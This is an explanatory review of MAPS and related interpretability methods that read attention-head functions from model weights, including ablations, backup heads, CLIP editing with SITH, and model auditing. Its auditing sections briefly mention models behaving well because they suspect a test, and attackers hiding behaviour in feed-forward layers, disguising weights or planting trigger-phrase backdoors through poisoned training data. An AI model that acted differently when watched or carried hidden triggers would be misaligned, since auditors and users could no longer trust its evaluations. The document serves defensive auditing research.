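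Elhelo and Geva removed heads in order of score, usually until they had removed every head with a score above zero or reached a limit of 150 (250 for Llama-3.1 70B), and they stopped early if accuracy reached zero. Of the 75 heads they removed for capitals in Pythia 12B, only 31 had met the 15% threshold, so the experiment supports the ranking of heads more than it supports the threshold. GPT-2 XL gives better evidence for the threshold, because removing 38 of its 60 classified heads reduced accuracy to zero.

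The prediction clearly fails for pronouns in Llama-3.1 70B. The model may have copied a pronoun from the examples in the prompt, such as "mother" to "she" and "tribe" to "they", or produced the answer in its feed-forward layers. Elhelo and Geva zeroed the heads only at the last position of the prompt, so anything the heads did at earlier positions was unaffected.

### When other heads compensate

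A drop may also be small because other parts of the model take over. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the gap between the right name's score and the other name's fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. They suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had caused this. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout.

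In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads take over from name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers raised the backups' direct contribution to the score gap from 0.57 to 1.68, and the gap fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Removing one or a few heads can therefore make them look unimportant when they aren't, which is a good reason to remove many at once, including some with low scores.

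*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that disabling the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large removed only 3.6% of the model's advantage on repeated text. Disabling all 184 heads in their group removed the entire advantage, but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Compensation on ordinary text is common but unpredictable. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families and found that later components usually restored only part of the lost effect, by an amount that varied widely from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which divides by a smaller number once a head's output is gone and so enlarges what remains. They found that zeroing a head, as Elhelo and Geva did, can change this divisor a great deal. The random-head comparison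 partly controls for such side effects, since zeroing random heads rarely did much harm. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports compensation when researchers stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of zeroing the heads.

Reading weights also has an advantage in finding backup heads. Gong and colleagues proved that, while the rest of the model is intact, a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head on measures such as its activity and the effect of removing it. Their method finds backups by removing the main heads first. A backup's W_VO is the same whether or not the head is active, so MAPS can detect its copying ability without removing any heads. MAPS can't show which heads the backup replaces or when.

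### Known heads and new ones

Elhelo and Geva checked whether MAPS could recover the heads that earlier studies had found. In GPT-2 small, it identified all three name movers and both heads that suppress names. It also identified 21 other name-copying heads. Six of these were among the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had found, so 15 were new. MAPS missed the other two backup heads, one that copies names and one that suppresses them. These figures come from the paper's appendix, which is the better guide because the main text gives 25 newly discovered heads without a breakdown.

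The new heads could be errors, or they could be heads that Wang and colleagues' sentences didn't activate. Elhelo and Geva found a correlation of 0.94 between the two kinds of score for the name-copying heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified, with attention restricted to the name. Most of these heads can therefore probably copy names, though, like head 11 in layer 8, they may do so only in certain contexts.

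Merullo and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 medium repeats names and colours from a text and how it produces capital cities. MAPS classified as name copiers all the heads they had described as movers, not counting five that appeared in a figure without explanation. It also recovered all of their capital heads. The main text reports 46 new heads, which is the sum of 31 further name copiers and 15 further capital heads. Some heads are likely to be counted twice, because Merullo and colleagues found that four of the seven heads that produce capitals also copy names or colours.

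### Shared functions and grouped heads

In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads perform relations from more than one of the four groups, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in the Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models. Between 20% and 36% of classified heads suppress at least one relation.

Elhelo and Geva also found that different models implement relations to similar degrees, judging by the highest-scoring head in each. For capitals, the highest score is 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.97 in both Pythia models and 0.87 in Llama-3.1 70B. Llama-3.1 8B is an exception at 0.49, although it answers 89% of the capital questions correctly. In each model, the scores for a relation are spread over many heads, so editing or removing a piece of knowledge may require changing many components.

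The Llama-3.1 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value matrices to make the model faster. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often perform the same relation or suppress it. The design explains some of this similarity, because heads that share W_V extract the same information from each position and can differ only in how W_O writes it out. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that recent large models commonly use this design or similar ones, so evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia may not fully apply to them.

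### Operations that token pairs can't express

For the relations Elhelo and Geva tested, the missing bias terms are probably the least serious of the limitations they list. They included the value bias when they measured the heads' real outputs, and the correlations were still mostly high.

The restriction to token pairs matters more. Elhelo and Geva say that MAPS would miss idioms and positional information, for example, and Wang and colleagues' study shows how important position can be. They identified 26 heads that together choose the right name. Counting backups, 13 of these copy or suppress names at the end of the process, and MAPS recovered 11 of them. The other 13 detect the repeated name and steer the name movers away from it, largely by passing along its position in the sentence, which no pair of tokens can represent.

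Elhelo and Geva suggest adding the missing W_QK to the method, which might help researchers write prompts that elicit a particular function. McDougall and colleagues had already projected W_QK for the suppressing head they studied. They calculated from the weights that, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head would attend most strongly to an earlier copy of a token when the model was about to predict that token. They cautioned that this idealised calculation did not fully match how the head attends on real text.

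## What input-free analysis offers an auditor, and how MAPS has been received

The Association for Computational Linguistics published Elhelo and Geva's paper in July 2025 as a long paper in the main proceedings of its Vienna meeting. There is little sign so far that other researchers have adopted the method. No independent replication or public dispute is known, so the evidence for MAPS as a whole still comes from Elhelo and Geva.

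Four later papers cover similar ground without citing MAPS. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, interpret the attention weights of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses weights to identify connected heads. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, and Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, explain heads by running the model. Some of the four papers' experiments are relevant to questions that the MAPS study left open.

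Gentile and colleagues come closest to criticising MAPS. They write that earlier projections into token space give incomplete interpretations because they rely on simple nearest-neighbour searches, which list the tokens closest to a vector. They are criticising work by Geva and colleagues on feed-forward layers as key-value memories, as well as work by Dar and colleagues and by Millidge and Black. The objection also applies in part to MAPS's GPT-4o pipeline, which gives GPT-4o only the top five tokens for each input. It is weaker against the relation score, which only measures whether a target chosen in advance ranks highly.

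A list of the tokens an attention head writes can miss what the head does. In the Projection Kernel paper, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira listed the tokens most closely associated with the output of each head in GPT-2 small. The list for head 6 in layer 10 included many political words, but the researchers could not tell whether the head makes those words more likely, even after examining its output on a large web corpus. Wang and colleagues had already identified this head as a backup name mover. The output of such a head depends on the name it reads, so a list of output tokens is unlikely to reveal the copying, but MAPS can test for it directly.

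### The case for auditing without inputs

An auditor wants to know whether a model can do something harmful or unintended that ordinary testing has not revealed. Elhelo and Geva report no audit experiment, so the case for using MAPS in audits is an inference that starts from their reasons for avoiding inputs.

One reason for an auditor to analyze a model's weights directly is that a set of test prompts may never trigger the function that matters. With the weights, the auditor doesn't have to guess the right prompt. Name copying by head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a harmless example of a function that test prompts might miss.

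Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. Elhelo and Geva note that a full account of a head could require running the model on its entire training corpus, which is impossible if the data is unavailable. Searching the weights takes far less. By a rough count of multiplications, finding the 30 most salient tokens for each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, along with the tokens they promote most, takes about as much computation as running the model on 11,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. This count excludes having GPT-4o read the results. The saving matters mainly for open-ended searches like this one, because an auditor who already has a relation in mind can test it with a few dozen prompts.

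The examples that activate a head most strongly can also be misleading, and Elhelo and Geva cite *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, on this point. Gentile and colleagues similarly worry that if an analyst infers what a head does from its responses to a collection of images, any bias in the collection will affect the answer.

Input-free analysis also gives a model no opportunity to react to a test, though Elhelo and Geva do not list this among their reasons for it. Models sometimes voice suspicion that they are being tested, and if a model behaves well because of that suspicion, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. An auditor can compute M without running the full model on a test.

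M is also difficult to disguise by rewriting the weights. Someone could multiply W_V by an invertible matrix A and W_O by its inverse, which would make both matrices look completely different. But the product is unchanged:

(W_V A)(A⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O = W_VO

Rotating the coordinates of the whole residual stream cancels out in the same way, apart from some complications with normalisation. But a developer or attacker could still train a model to keep unwanted behaviour somewhere M doesn't cover, such as the feed-forward layers.

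### What an audit needs besides the table

An auditor needs the model's weights to do input-free analysis. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally keep the weights private, so an outside auditor would need their cooperation.

An auditor also needs to know when a behaviour occurs. Suppose M shows that a head promotes an insult when it attends to a politician's name. How much this matters depends on what later layers do with the head's output and on when the head attends to the name, which involves W_QK, a matrix that M leaves out.

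Hayes and colleagues recorded where the attention heads of four models attend on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and had a language model write Python programs that predict these patterns from the text alone. Producing all 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150. They scored each program by how much its predicted attention overlapped with the real attention. According to the main text, the best program for each head, chosen from the whole collection, scored an average of 69% in GPT-2 small and 74% in TinyLlama, but the appendix gives 61% and 67%. Replacing a quarter of a model's heads with programs raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by as little as 16%.

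Many of the programs simply attend to the first token. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs was no better than deleting the heads until the researchers had replaced about a quarter of them. The larger problem for an auditor is that the programs come from attention on simple stories. If a head reacts to a rare phrase that no story contains, its program will probably miss the reaction, just as a set of test prompts would. Projecting W_QK needs no sample text, but McDougall and colleagues found that the result did not fully match how the head they studied attended in practice.

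Weights can also suggest which heads work together. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the directions an earlier head writes to with the directions a later head reads when it forms its queries, keys or values. Their measure, the Projection Kernel, adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions:

PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i

In GPT-2 small, the Projection Kernel runs from 0 (no overlap) to 64 (complete overlap). They tested whether the highest-scoring pairs contained heads with known roles, mostly from Wang and colleagues' study. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one roughly 0.25, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the measure introduced by Elhage and colleagues. It did less well on connections through the value matrix, where it scored 0.289, below three of the four alternatives.

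Using the Projection Kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues also noticed head 7 in layer 4, which seemed to connect with many other heads. They then examined its attention on text and found that each position mostly attends to itself. An auditor could likewise use the weights to find suspicious heads and then run the model to learn what they do. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters and warn that the method may not suit newer designs in which heads share weights.

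### Concepts larger than a token pair

Auditors usually care about broad categories of behaviour, such as deception or toxic language, which are hard to write as a list of source and target tokens. Basile and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using only a list of output words. They ran Mistral-7B on a set of prompts, collected each head's output, and measured what share of the variation in that output they could reconstruct from the unembedding vectors of the listed words. They considered the heads with the highest shares the most specialised in the concept those words represent.

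To check their choices, they reversed the sign of these heads' outputs. Reversing 32 heads chosen using toxic words cut the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original level on one set of prompts and 49% on another. For random heads from the same layers, the medians were 113% and 95%. Matching the layers makes this a stronger control than the one in the MAPS study. The result is good evidence that a few heads can have a large effect on a broad category of output.

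But the method needs inputs, and the toxic words came from Mistral's own responses, so the researchers had already seen the behaviour they were looking for. MAPS might allow a similar search without inputs. Each column of M contains the scores that one output token gets from every possible input token. An auditor could take the columns for a list of toxic words and look for the heads and input tokens that most promote those words. The auditor would have to correct for the length of the input embeddings, because it affects comparisons within a column. Elhelo and Geva describe the columns but use rows for both analyses, so their experiments don't show how well this would work.

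*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey for which Geva was a senior adviser, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. With MAPS, an auditor could waste time on one of GPT-4o's spurious descriptions, but running the model should expose the mistake. Finding nothing suspicious is more dangerous, because the auditor has checked only direct paths between single tokens. The weaker ablation results for Llama-3.1 suggest that newer models may carry out some functions largely by other means.

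### Reading and editing CLIP through its weights

Gentile and colleagues' experiments are closer to an audit. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), applies a singular value decomposition to each head's W_VO in the part of CLIP that processes images. For an input vector x, this gives:

x W_VO = Σ_i σ_i (x · u_i) v_i

Each u_i is a direction the head reads, v_i is the direction it writes in response, and σ_i is the strength of the connection. SITH then approximates v_i as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary, favouring concepts that resemble one another. For one direction in the last layer, these included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The method needs no images, but it runs CLIP's text encoder on the name of every concept.

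Setting σ_i to zero removes one connection and leaves the rest of the head intact. Gentile and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds. They used a language model to identify directions related to backgrounds, then removed them. In a separate experiment, they removed directions related to nudity, violence and other unsafe content, and measured how often an unsafe query returned the matching safe item in the top ten results.

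| Test | Original CLIP | After SITH edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall accuracy | 73.5% | 82.7% | 72.0% (random directions removed) |
| Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group | 47.9% | 70.6% | 45.1% (random directions removed) |
| Safe result for an unsafe text query | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% (Safe-CLIP) |
| Safe result for an unsafe image query | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% (Safe-CLIP) |

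The Waterbirds edit worked very well and slightly outperformed a method that removes entire heads based on their responses to a large image collection. That method reached 68.0% on the worst group. The safety edit had almost no effect on unsafe text queries and only a small one on unsafe image queries. Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers trained to avoid unsafe content, did much better, although it started from different CLIP weights.

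It isn't clear why the two edits had different results. CLIP may process unsafe content partly in its feed-forward layers, which SITH doesn't analyse, or the labels may have missed some relevant directions. Either way, an auditor can't assume that removing every direction with a worrying label will remove the behaviour. Gentile and colleagues also knew which flaws they were looking for and needed test images to check whether the edits had worked.

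### Detecting what later training changed

An auditor might also want to know what someone has trained a model to do since its release. Dar and colleagues found words for judging films in the weight changes of a model trained on film reviews. Gentile and colleagues later trained CLIP further on pictures of flowers, pets or birds. They then subtracted each head's original W_VO from the new one and used SITH to describe the strongest directions in the difference.

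Most of the descriptions, such as "alpine flowers", "english bulldog" and "black catbird", matched the subject of the new training. The same was true with LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute and learns a small correction to the original weights. The directions each head writes to had hardly moved overall, so the subject would have been hard to see in the new weights alone, but the subtraction revealed it. Interpreting the difference required none of the training pictures.

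The language model judging these descriptions was given the subject and only had to classify them as relevant or irrelevant. An auditor would have to work out the subject. This seems feasible when all the new training concerns flowers, but a planted behaviour would probably be harder to find. An attacker could mix a few harmful examples into a large amount of ordinary data, or train the model to misbehave only after a rare trigger phrase. The auditor would also need the weights from before the attack.

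Neither Dar and colleagues nor Gentile and colleagues hid a behaviour in a model for someone else to find. In a more realistic test, auditors would get the weights from before and after a secret change and write down what they think changed. They could then run the model to check. Some of the models should have only harmless changes, to measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

### Other ways to make weights readable

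Parameter decomposition also splits weight matrices into simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. Unlike a singular value decomposition, it learns from data which pieces to use. For this reason, Gentile and colleagues call two earlier versions from 2025 data-dependent.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the approach to a language model's attention layers. For each head in layer 1, it lists the pieces of the value and output matrices that align most closely with the head's W_VO. For one head, three of the top five value pieces have labels related to punctuation, and another responds to word prefixes and partial words. The top output piece is labelled "first token of the sequence", a position that MAPS can't express as a pair of tokens. The paper compiled the lists for data on which a particular piece of the key matrix affects the model's behaviour,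 so they may not describe what the heads do on other text. It notes that pieces outside the top five can still align meaningfully with a head.

Weight-sparse transformers have mostly zero weights, so they have far fewer connections to interpret. Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training as interpretability by design, because it builds readability into the model during training. An auditor with an ordinary, finished model can't use this approach directly. Someone would have to train a sparse model, and the auditor would then need evidence that it works the same way as the original.
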